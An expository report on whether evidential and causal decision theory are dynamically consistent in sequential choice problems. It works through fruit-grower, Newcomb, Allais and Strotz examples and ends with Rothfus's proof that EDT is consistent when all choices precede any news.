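# Dynamic consistency of causal and evidential decision theory in restricted classes of decision problems

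## Decision trees, plans and the two decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain about facts that affect the result. Its orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Two versions of this rule dominate the philosophical literature, and they differ over which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probabilities she would assign to the outcomes on learning that she had taken the option. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she uses the probability that taking the option would bring about each outcome.

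Philosophers have mostly compared the two theories on single choices. But many decisions come in sequences, with information arriving in between, and an agent who faces a sequence can make a plan. A decision theory is dynamically consistent if a plan that meets its standard at the start still meets it as the agent carries the plan out. EDT and CDT are each consistent in some problems and inconsistent in others. This raises the questions of which classes of problems each theory handles consistently and whether consistency within a narrow class is any reason to accept the theory.

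### A tree and its plans

A table can represent a single choice, with options in the rows and states of the world in the columns. For a sequence of choices, decision theorists draw a tree. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use three kinds of node: choice nodes, where the agent acts; natural nodes, where she learns something about the world; and terminal nodes, where a branch ends. Each node n has a proposition S(n), which sums up what the agent knows when she reaches it.

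The sample tree starts with a choice node. One move ends the problem immediately, and the other leads to a natural node, where the agent learns whether some event E has occurred. In either case, she then reaches another choice node with two moves.

As an example of this tree, suppose a fruit grower can sell her crop today for $50,000 or wait for tomorrow's weather forecast. If she waits, the forecast will either warn of frost or not. In both cases she must then decide whether to pick the fruit early, for a sure $40,000, or leave it to ripen. Ripe fruit will sell for $80,000, but a frost would leave her with nothing.

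A plan specifies one move for every choice node that the agent could reach by following it. The grower has five:

| Plan | If the forecast warns of frost | If it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | – | – | $50,000 |
| Wait, then pick early regardless | pick early | pick early | $40,000 |
| Wait, then leave the fruit regardless | leave | leave | $51,200 |
| Wait, then follow the forecast | pick early | leave | $59,200 |
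| Wait, then defy the forecast | leave | pick early | $32,000 |

The two middle columns show each plan's continuation, which is the part still to be carried out at a later node. Selling today has no continuation at the later choice nodes because an agent who sells today never reaches them.

Huttegger and Rothfus define plans formally by working back from the ends of the tree. At a terminal node n, the only plan is S(n) itself. At a choice node, a plan combines a move to one of the next nodes with a plan available at that node. At a natural node, a plan contains one conditional for each thing the agent might discover (if S(n₁), then this plan; if S(n₂), then that one). The continuation p(n′) of a plan p at a later node n′ is whichever plan available at n′ is consistent with p. The definition does not specify how to read the "if", and whether EDT is consistent depends on the reading.

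Their trees differ from textbook trees in one respect. The agent can learn from passing a choice node as well as a natural node, so her own acts can count as evidence for her.

### Changing one's mind by conditionalisation

Both theories assume that the agent revises her beliefs by conditionalisation. If she learns E and nothing more, her new probability for any proposition X is her old probability for X given E:

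P_new(X) = P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Suppose the grower initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to the forecast warning of frost, 0.3 to a warning followed by frost, and 0.06 to frost without a warning. If she hears the warning, her probability of frost rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If no warning comes, it falls to 0.06 / 0.6, or 0.1.

The last column of the table follows from these figures. After a warning, leaving the fruit has an expected value of 0.25 × $80,000 = $20,000, which is worse than the $40,000 from picking early. With no warning, leaving it is worth 0.9 × $80,000 = $72,000, which is better. Following the forecast is therefore worth 0.4 × $40,000 + 0.6 × $72,000 = $59,200, the highest of the five plans. She will also be content to carry out this plan, because after either forecast she will prefer the move it assigns.

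The grower's tastes stay the same throughout, as do those of the agents in the standard arguments about dynamic consistency. If such an agent abandons her plan, any fault lies in how she evaluates her options, since her desires haven't changed and she hasn't updated carelessly.

### Two ways of weighting outcomes

The grower's sums use ordinary expected utility. Let the states K be a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and let u(A, K) be the value of taking option A when K is true. Then:

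EU(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

The sum runs over all the states. The formula comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which each state has a single probability, whatever the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes Savage's states as features of the world that the agent cannot control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the error of ignoring that proviso with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states with fixed probabilities, when studying would make passing more likely.

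One remedy is to let the probability of a state vary with the act. Richard Jeffrey took this course in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) describes the result as a second table alongside the table of values, giving the probability of each state on each act. This is the formula of EDT:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K)

Jeffrey called V desirability. It measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and it applies to any proposition at all, acts included. The desirability of "X or Y", where X and Y exclude each other, is an average of the two weighted by their probabilities:

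V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) V(Y)

Learning changes desirabilities as well as probabilities. In Huttegger and Rothfus's version, the desirability of X after the agent has learned E is the old V(X and E) minus the old V(E). Subtracting V(E) sets the value of news she already has to zero. It doesn't affect the ranking of her options, because it subtracts the same amount from every option.

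The other remedy keeps one probability per state and chooses the states with more care. In CDT the states K must lie outside the agent's causal influence, and the formula is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

This formula has the same form as Savage's, but CDT explicitly interprets "no control" causally. Skyrms (1990) argues in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Savage's theory gives the right answers when the acts cannot causally influence the states.

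For the student, suitable states are hypotheses about how the result depends on what he does. He might think it 50% likely that he would pass only if he studied, 30% likely that he would pass either way and 20% likely that he would fail either way. He cannot influence which of these is true. If passing raises his utility by 10 and studying lowers it by 2, then U(study) = 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, while U(not study) = 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study. The calculation accounts for the effect of studying because the states specify how the result depends on it. David Lewis, who gave this formulation in 1981, called such states dependency hypotheses.

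CDT has other formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the contrast between V and U in 1978. Their formulation uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to study, I would pass". Brian Skyrms separated the factors K that the agent cannot influence from the factors C that she can. On his account, u(A, K) is itself an expected value, the sum over C of P(C | K and A) u(C, K, A). The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and Lewis's is the simplest to work with.

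V and U correspond to two ways of supposing that one does something. Fusco illustrates them in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* with a Rolex. Learning that I own one gives me good evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer. An evidentialist evaluates an act as if she were learning that she had done it, while a causalist evaluates it as something she brings about. So when a causalist is certain that her act has no effect on a state, supposing the act does not change her probability for that state.

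### Newcomb's problem

In most everyday decisions the two formulas give the same ranking. The standard example where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). She knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing.

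| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate, and let value be linear in dollars. An evidentialist then calculates:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A causalist observes that the prediction lies in the past, so that her choice cannot affect it. She needs a single probability q that the million is in the box:

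U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is $1,000 better whatever q may be, and indeed $1,000 better whatever the box holds.

The main argument for one-boxing is that nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000, while nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000. Causalists reply that the problem rewards people for being irrational. They argue that the million is already either in the box or not, and in either case an agent who takes only that box gets $1,000 less than they would have by taking both.

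The theories can disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these prizes, an evidentialist takes one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Fusco insists that this accuracy must hold conditional on each act, and recalls Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the puzzle. Stalnaker thought that almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everybody. Such a predictor always leaves the opaque box empty, so one-boxing is no evidence of a million, and an evidentialist takes both boxes.

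The conflict can also arise without a predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, its essential feature is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does not help cause it. For instance, an illness and an attractive habit might share a cause, so that indulging the habit is a sign of the illness but does not cause it. Or two people who think alike might each have to decide, in isolation, whether to cooperate with the other. Each can treat her own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate, even though it does not influence the other's choice.

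Drawn as a tree, Newcomb's problem is a choice node followed by a natural node at which the agent opens the opaque box. The natural node comes second, even though the prediction was made before the choice, because a tree follows the order in which the agent learns things. After taking one box, she conditionalises on having done so and is 99% confident that it contains a million, whether she is an evidentialist or a causalist. Ahmed bases his case against CDT on this point in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, arguing that a causalist ignores what an option indicates about things it does not cause when she chooses, but has to take the same evidence into account in her next decision.

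### Act–state independence and conservative theories

Newcomb's problem divides the theories because the act is evidence about a state that it cannot affect. A natural way to set such cases aside is to require act–state independence. The condition holds when no available act or plan changes the agent's probabilities for the states that fix its results:

P(K | A) = P(K), for every available A and every such state K

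The grower's problem meets the condition if she does not treat her own moves as evidence about the weather. Her probability of frost then changes with the forecast but not with her decision to wait for it. Newcomb's problem fails the condition because the probability of a million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

Independence concerns the agent's own probabilities, so it can hold for one person and fail for another who faces the same boxes. Someone who has seen the million in the opaque box is certain it is there, whichever act she supposes she will perform. Independence therefore holds for her, and EDT and CDT both favour taking the extra $1,000.

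The condition can be treated as a limit on the problems under discussion, but some philosophers treat it as a demand on the agent. Schwarz mentions the view that a person who is deliberating should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past, and notes that if this is right, even an evidentialist should take both boxes. A similar condition, called Autonomy, appears in Rothfus's dissertation *The Logic of Planning* (2020) and requires a rational agent to take the evidential import of her acts to coincide with their causal import as she sees it. Defending such a demand requires an argument that somebody who believes in a 99% accurate predictor, and thinks that she is predictable too, has made a mistake. No such argument is needed if the condition only limits the problems under discussion, in which case it just has to be stated clearly.

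In this report, a decision theory is conservative if it agrees with ordinary expected utility maximisation whenever act–state independence holds. This is not an established term, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly uses "conservative generalisation" for a desired extension of the expected utility rule to agents without precise probabilities. EDT and CDT are both conservative, because P(K | A) equals P(K) under independence. Conservatism does not constrain what a theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, where independence fails.

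A word for the whole family is useful because EDT and CDT are not the only theories that have difficulties with plans. Rothfus argues in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that, under the epistemic assumptions that make EDT and CDT dynamically inconsistent, every theory satisfying a certain pair of attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent.

Some serious theories fall outside the family. The usual motivation for them is Maurice Allais's puzzle about a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing on either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble on $2,500 in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise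 expected utility, because the first requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Picking an option gives no evidence about which ticket will be drawn, so act–state independence holds in both choices. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory still permits the popular pair of answers. It adds a function that represents how far the agent will trade a chance of something good against a risk of something bad. Her theory is therefore not conservative, and it departs from the orthodox rule for reasons unrelated to predictors or to the difference between causes and signs.

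## What dynamic consistency requires

The fruit grower is content to keep to her plan whichever forecast she hears. To state this property in general, let Π(T, n) be the set of plans available at node n of a tree T, and let D(Π(T, n)) be the plans in that set that the agent finds acceptable. On the definition that Huttegger and Rothfus use, she is dynamically consistent in T if the following holds for all nodes a and b, where a comes before b on some branch:

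If p ∈ D(Π(T, a)) and p makes it possible to reach b, then p(b) ∈ D(Π(T, b)).

Dynamic consistency requires that if a plan is acceptable to an agent at node a and could take her to a later node b, the rest of the plan is acceptable to her at b. An agent is dynamically consistent if she meets this condition in every tree, and a decision theory is dynamically consistent if every agent who conforms to it is. Consistency within a restricted class is weaker because it covers only the trees in that class.

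The condition applies at every node. Suppose an agent starts out in favour of a plan, turns against it halfway, and then favours it again in time to complete it. A reviewer objected to Huttegger and Rothfus that it seems harsh to call her irrational, since she has done what she set out to do. They reply that she can criticise herself by the standards she held at the midpoint. If the tree had started there, she would have failed to carry out the plan she then thought best, and her initial judgement takes no priority over the later one.

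The definition does not constrain an agent's choices at nodes that her plan rules out. An agent who arrives at such a node has made a mistake or acted irrationally, and she may have learned something about herself that overturns her earlier evaluations.

### Why the condition runs in one direction

The definition does not include the converse, which would say that a plan is acceptable at the start if its continuation is acceptable later. Taken literally, the converse would be absurd, because someone who turns down $10 and must then choose between $5 and $3 should take the $5, even though turning down the $10 was never acceptable. A more sensible converse would apply only at nodes to which some acceptable plan leads. Economists often want the condition to hold in both directions, and Siniscalchi (2010) defines dynamic consistency this way in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*.

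Huttegger and Rothfus reject the two-way condition because some prospects are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Kay does not think a six-day beach holiday with her children is better or worse than a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day improves the holiday but still doesn't make it better than the course.

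Suppose Kay can book the seven-day holiday now, or wait and choose later between the course and a six-day holiday. At the start, waiting and then taking the course is acceptable, but waiting and then taking the six-day holiday is not, because the seven-day holiday is available and better. Once she has waited, only the course and the six-day holiday are left, and both are acceptable because neither is better than the other. She therefore violates even the more sensible two-way condition. She satisfies the one-way condition, because every plan that was acceptable at the start still has an acceptable continuation.

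Kay may therefore end up with six days at the beach when she could have had seven. Huttegger and Rothfus accept this because they think being able to avoid inferior plans matters more for a rational agent than being certain to avoid them. EDT and CDT assign a number to every option, so neither theory produces gaps like Kay's. Her case supports choosing the weaker norm but poses no difficulty for either theory.

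Huttegger and Rothfus also define a stronger condition, preference stability, which covers plans that the agent does not intend to follow. If she ranks plan p at least as high as plan p′, and both could take her to b, then at b she must still rank the continuation of p at least as high as that of p′. The idea is that a rational agent who fails to follow her best plan should follow her second best rather than her third.

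### Judging whole plans and judging single acts

A plan can be judged as a whole or by the separate acts that make it up. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes several principles for sequences of choices in which the agent learns nothing relevant between choices. He calls a plan choosable if someone choosing among whole plans could rationally choose it.

| Principle | If a plan… | …then |
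|---|---|---|
| DC1 | is choosable | each of its acts is a rational choice when its turn comes |
| DC2 | maximises expected utility | each of its acts maximises expected utility after the earlier acts |
| DC3 | is choosable | its continuation is choosable at any later point, after the earlier parts |

DC3 is the standard principle, and it matches Huttegger and Rothfus's definition for these simple sequences.

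An example from Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, shows that a plan can satisfy DC3 but fail DC1. A professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it, but he believes that if he accepts, he will procrastinate and never write it. Choosing among whole plans, he would pick accepting and writing, and once he had accepted, writing would still be better than not writing. But accepting, judged as a single act, is worse than declining, because he expects not to write the article.

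Schwarz considers ideally rational agents, who don't suffer from weakness of will. Even they may be unsure what they would do later if two options would then be equally good. This uncertainty can affect the value of an act now without affecting the value of any complete plan.

DC2 differs from the others because it concerns plans that maximise expected utility, whether or not the agent could rationally choose them. In some problems with a predictor, a plan has the highest causal expected utility only while the agent is confident that she will not follow it. Schwarz therefore thinks DC2 is highly implausible for a causalist, whereas DC3 holds on some versions of CDT.

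He also doubts that DC3 deserves its popularity. DC3 compares the agent's view of a plan at the start with her view partway through, even if a rational agent would never have taken the first step. He sees no reason why her attitude to a plan should stay stable while she carries it out if carrying it out would be irrational. He thinks DC1 is the condition that matters. This is a fair criticism of DC3 as a complete account of good planning, but it has less force where the early steps are unobjectionable and the problem arises later.

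### The Allais preferences as a sequence

In Allais's puzzle, many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first choice but the gamble on $2,500 in the second, and these preferences lead to a failure of this kind. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a game that exploits people who have them.

At noon, the organiser rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and pays nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, the organiser looks at a switch. If the switch is at Y, he pays $2,400. If it is at X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y. The agent can pay a penny before noon to move it to X, and if the game continues after the first roll, she can pay another penny to move it back. If these are her only chances to touch the switch, she has three plans:

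| Plan | First die shows 1–34 | First die shows 35–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at Y | $2,400 | $0 |
| Move it to X and leave it there | 33/34 chance of $2,500, minus 1 cent | minus 1 cent |
| Move it to X, then back to Y | $2,400, minus 2 cents | minus 1 cent |

Before noon, X offers a 33% chance of $2,500 and Y a 34% chance of $2,400. An agent with the popular preferences favours X and pays her penny to switch to it. If the first die then shows 34 or less, Y offers a certain $2,400, while X still carries a risk of winning nothing. She now favours Y and pays another penny to return the switch to its original position. She ends up two cents worse off than if she had left the switch alone, or one cent worse off if the first die ends the game.

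The agent is dynamically inconsistent because moving the switch to X and leaving it there is acceptable before noon, but leaving it there is unacceptable after the roll. If we ignore the pennies, an expected utility maximiser cannot reverse her preference like this. X and Y differ only if the first die shows 34 or less. Learning that it did divides the probabilities on both sides of her comparison by 0.34, so the larger side stays larger.

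### Three ways to deal with a foreseeable reversal

The agent who pays both pennies is a myopic chooser. At each point she starts on whichever plan looks best, without considering whether she will carry it out.

A sophisticated chooser predicts, before noon, that she would move the switch back after a favourable roll. She therefore cannot count on herself to leave it at X, and her real alternatives are to leave it at Y or to waste her pennies. She leaves it at Y. This protects her from the sure loss, but she has to give up the plan she liked best, and she might pay somebody to jam the switch at X. Ulysses was sophisticated in this sense when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

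Sophistication can cost an agent more than pennies. In an example from Siniscalchi, an agent chooses between two contracts whose payoffs depend on a ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. The first pays $900,000 on balls 1 to 11 and $1,000,000 on the others. The second also pays $1,000,000 on balls 12 to 100, but if the ball is between 1 and 11, she then chooses between a sure $1,000,000 and a gamble that pays $5,000,000 on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1.

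An agent with Allais-type preferences initially wants to take the second contract and then the sure million. But she foresees that she would gamble when the time came, and she now considers taking the second contract and then gambling worse than the first contract, so she takes the first. It never pays more than the plan she wanted, and it pays $100,000 less on eleven of the balls. A sophisticated chooser may even turn down free information if refusing it also limits what she can do later.

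A resolute chooser pays one penny to move the switch to X and leaves it there, because that was her plan. She gets the prospect she wanted at noon and pays nothing for a commitment device. But after the roll she has to pass up an option she would take if she were starting afresh, and it isn't obvious why doing so is rational.

### From Strotz to Hammond and McClennen

These ideas came from an economic problem about saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume over several years and gives less weight to satisfaction the further away it is. Suppose he gives a weight of 1 to satisfaction now, 1/2 to satisfaction in a year and 1/3 to satisfaction in two years. In 1956, he prefers 17 units of satisfaction in 1958 to 10 units in 1957, since 17/3 is more than 10/2. When 1957 arrives, he compares 10 with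 17/2 and takes the 10. His preference changes because the two dates are closer, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

Strotz showed that a person who discounts by distance in time avoids such reversals only if the weight they give to satisfaction t years away has the form kᵗ, so that each extra year reduces it by the same proportion. He called this the harmony case. This is an early consistency result for a restricted class of preferences rather than of decision problems.

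Outside the harmony case, a person who does not notice the conflict typically becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. Someone who notices it can bind himself in advance or pick the best plan among those he will follow. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) traces the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice to Strotz's article. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in being at odds with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account. But he thought it irrational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best, which is an objection to resolute choice.

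Peter Hammond used decision trees to argue for expected utility itself, first in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Suppose an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, and a chance node gives her the choice between them with probability q and gives her N otherwise. She will take L if she reaches the choice, so her behaviour in the tree amounts to choosing "L with probability q, otherwise N" over "M with probability q, otherwise N". If only consequences matter, and not the shape of the tree, she must make the same choice when offered the two mixtures directly. This requirement is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The Allais preferences violate it where L is the sure $2,400, M is the 33/34 chance of $2,500, N is nothing and q is 0.34.

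Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives the current version of the argument. He requires that, in every finite tree, the agent's preferences between pairs of consequences can explain her behaviour as avoiding consequences she could predict she would regret. He proves that preferences meet this requirement if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two options have the same result make no difference to their ranking. With continuity and some further assumptions, the agent must maximise expected utility. This requirement is much stronger than Huttegger and Rothfus's, since completeness rules out Kay's preferences.

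Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, explains that deriving independence from dynamic consistency takes further conditions, including separability and plan reduction. Separability requires the agent to choose at a later node as she would if the rest of the tree had never existed. Plan reduction requires her to value a plan only for the chances it gives her of various consequences. Faria defends a model that keeps dynamic consistency but gives up reduction. The model suits someone who values hope, and so prefers to find out later whether she has won even if her chances are the same.

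Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, note that standard models cannot in general combine time consistency with two other attractive features: separating attitudes to time from attitudes to risk, and allowing an agent not to care when a risk is resolved.

McClennen gives up separability instead. His resolute chooser treats a decision in the middle of a plan differently from the same decision on its own, because she has a plan to complete. In the chapter *Connections*, he describes resolute choice as a pragmatically defensible solution for agents whose way of evaluating options conflicts with expected utility theory.

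EDT and CDT are both versions of expected utility theory, so neither permits the Allais preferences. But Hammond's argument does not show that either theory is dynamically consistent in general, because the probabilities at his chance nodes are fixed in advance and the agent's choices are no evidence about how the lotteries will turn out. When acts are evidence about the state of the world, the two theories must be examined separately.

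### Is dynamic inconsistency irrational?

Huttegger and Rothfus think the basic problem with an inconsistent agent is that she can foresee reversing her own judgement about which plan is best. A plan already contains a response to each thing she might learn while carrying it out. If she endorsed the plan with all those contingencies in mind, learning that one of them has occurred should not make her reject it.

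They add that inconsistency typically exposes an agent to a dynamic Dutch book, a series of bets or trades that she accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The two pennies are a small example. Sophistication prevents this, but it has the other drawbacks described above. An agent who prefers plan A to plan B but expects to change her mind may pay to commit herself to A, and she then does worse than someone who would have carried out A without paying.

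However, a dynamically consistent agent may still pay for commitment. Yudkowsky discusses a game of McClennen's in which Row moves first and Column second. Column gains by exploiting Row whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays defensively, so they get 2 units each. If Column could credibly promise not to exploit Row, Row would cooperate, getting 4 units while Column got 3. Column therefore has reason to pay for a way to make that promise, but his preferences never reverse, since he is paying to change Row's behaviour. In the Allais game, the agent needs to constrain only her own later choice, so a private resolution would serve her just as well as a commitment device.

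Hedden rejects this whole style of argument. One of his examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who is fervently left-wing and knows that he will be just as fervently right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 when he is 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the donation he can make then, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

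Hedden argues that a sequence of acts can't be rational or irrational, because an agent's options are only her present decisions. Options must be things that she can do and believes she can do, and they must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. This is his reply to the argument that the nobleman's preferences must be irrational because he acts irrationally whatever he does, either by making both donations, which is an irrational sequence, or by holding back from one when making it was rational. On Hedden's view, if the nobleman believes that he can bind his older self, he is irrational not to decide now on a better sequence, but if he believes that he can't, each of his decisions may be reasonable. His younger and older selves are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act rationally and together produce a result that neither wants.

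Hedden also points out that philosophers don't apply the argument from loss evenly. Satan's Apple, a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, is an example. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the rest. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Few philosophers conclude that she was irrational to want each piece, so a foreseeable loss over time cannot be enough to prove irrationality.

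I think this is a good reply to the argument from loss, but a weaker one to the argument from foreseeable reversal. The nobleman changes his mind about the plan because his values change. When philosophers test EDT and CDT for consistency, the agent's values stay fixed and she learns only what the plan allowed for. If she still turns against the plan, the same theory has ranked the same courses of action differently at different times. Hedden could say that the two rankings answer different questions, one for each time, and that neither is wrong. Whether that is satisfactory depends on whether endorsing a plan already commits the agent to a view about what to do later. If it does, as Huttegger and Rothfus suppose, her two judgements conflict. They also mention a more modest position, which they find in work by Wlodek Rabinowicz, that even someone who doubts that rationality requires consistency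 has practical reasons to want it.

Another defence of inconsistent agents is that they lose because they cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say this about Eve. If she could irrevocably commit herself to taking, say, the first hundred pieces, standard decision theory would let her do so, and she would stay in Eden with most of the apple. Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would also excuse the agent with the switch, who would lose nothing by her reversal if she could jam the switch at X for free.

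Meacham rejects the defence that an agent who follows the theory would do well if she could bind herself. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem does not make the theory's advice any better in the original one. He accepts that a theory is not at fault if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. But some theories can avoid it, such as one that tells the agent to choose whatever she would initially have wanted to bind herself to.

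He also separates this kind of binding from willpower, the capacity to form a plan and then invariably carry it out. Willpower does not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because she would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory at every step anyway, and she can complete any other plan only by departing from the theory. Likewise, resolute choice does not make evidential or causal decision theory dynamically consistent, because an agent who sticks to a plan that her theory now ranks below another has stopped following the theory.

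## When evidential decision theory reverses its plans

Ahmed argues that CDT is dynamically inconsistent and that philosophers should therefore prefer EDT. Rothfus replies in *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020) by proving that EDT is dynamically consistent within a restricted class of problems and showing how an evidentialist can become incoherent outside that class. He had already made the second point in a 2018 talk, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, using an example of Skyrms's to show that evidentialists do little better than causalists.

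Desirability applies only to propositions, so an evidentialist must express each plan as a proposition before she can rank it. Rothfus notes in *The Logic of Planning* that most earlier work on sequential choice used theories like Savage's, which separate acts, states and outcomes sharply. In such a theory any assignment of outcomes to states is an act, so a plan is an act too. Jeffrey's theory has no such category of acts. A plan with no contingencies is still easy to express, because "take one box, then keep it" is a conjunction of two claims about what the agent does. EDT's difficulties come from the "if" in plans that depend on what the agent learns.

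### Making a choice never changes the ranking

Rothfus's paper contains a lemma about choice nodes, and Huttegger and Rothfus use it again in their later work. Suppose an agent at choice node n can move to node n′, and plans p and p′ both begin with this move. Then, according to the lemma, she ranks p at least as high as p′ at n if and only if she ranks the continuation of p at least as high as the continuation of p′ at n′.

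The proof is short. Call the two continuations r and r′. By the definition of a plan at a choice node, p is the conjunction "S(n′) and r", and p′ is "S(n′) and r′". When the agent moves to n′ she learns S(n′), and the rule for updating desirabilities gives:

V_n′(r) = V_n(S(n′) and r) − V_n(S(n′)) = V_n(p) − V_n(S(n′))

V_n′(r′) = V_n(S(n′) and r′) − V_n(S(n′)) = V_n(p′) − V_n(S(n′))

Both lines subtract the same number, so:

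V_n′(r) − V_n′(r′) = V_n(p) − V_n(p′)

The order of the two plans and the distance between them therefore stay the same. According to Huttegger and Rothfus, this is because each plan already specifies the choice, so the agent took the significance of making it into account when she first evaluated the plan. The proof requires her to give both plans positive probability, because V is undefined for a proposition that she is certain is false. It does not depend on how she reads any "if" inside r and r′.

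Newcomb's problem with one extra step illustrates the lemma. Suppose that after taking one box or both, but before opening anything, the agent can sell the contents of the opaque box unseen for $600,000. The predictor is 99% accurate about the first choice, and selling is no further evidence about the prediction. She has four plans:

| Plan | Desirability at the start |
|---|---|
| Take one box and keep the contents | $990,000 |
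| Take one box and sell the contents | $600,000 |
| Take both boxes and keep the contents | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes and sell the contents of the opaque one | $601,000 |

The best plan is to take one box and keep the contents. Suppose she also thinks that she is 90% likely to keep the contents if she takes one box. The desirability of taking one box is then 0.9 × $990,000 + 0.1 × $600,000 = $951,000. Once she has taken it, keeping the contents has a desirability of $990,000 − $951,000 = $39,000 and selling them has a desirability of $600,000 − $951,000 = −$351,000, so keeping them is still $390,000 better.

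The agent's first move gave her strong evidence about the contents of the box, which she could not influence. This evidence did not make her abandon her plan, because she had already used it to rank the plans.

### A class in which EDT is consistent

The lemma implies that EDT is dynamically consistent in every tree where no choice node comes after a natural node. In these trees the agent makes all her choices before she learns the outcome of any natural node.

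To prove this, suppose that plan p has maximal desirability at a choice node n and begins with a move to n′. If some plan r′ at n′ were better than the continuation of p, then the plan "S(n′) and r′" would be available at n and, by the lemma, better than p. Since p is maximal, there is no such r′. The same argument applies at n′ and at each choice node after it. Once the agent reaches a natural node, she has no choices left, so each later node offers only one plan, which is trivially the best.

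The proof also establishes preference stability in these trees, because the lemma shows that all plans that begin with the same move, including the inferior ones, keep their order.

The condition concerns when the agent receives news. Newcomb's problem meets it because the agent learns what is in the opaque box only after her last choice. The version with a buyer meets it too. Requiring only that no news arrive between two choices would not be enough, because an agent could form a plan, hear news that turns her against it, and then make her only choice.

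Act–state independence fails in both Newcomb problems, so EDT does not need it to be consistent in this class. By contrast, Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT violates DC1 even when the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between choices.

The result concerns whole plans, but an evidentialist might instead judge each move on its own. The desirability of taking one box is an average over the plans that begin that way, weighted by how likely she is to follow each. Suppose she expects to sell the contents whatever she takes. Taking one box is then worth about $600,000 to her and taking both about $601,000, so she takes both, even though the best plan begins with taking one.

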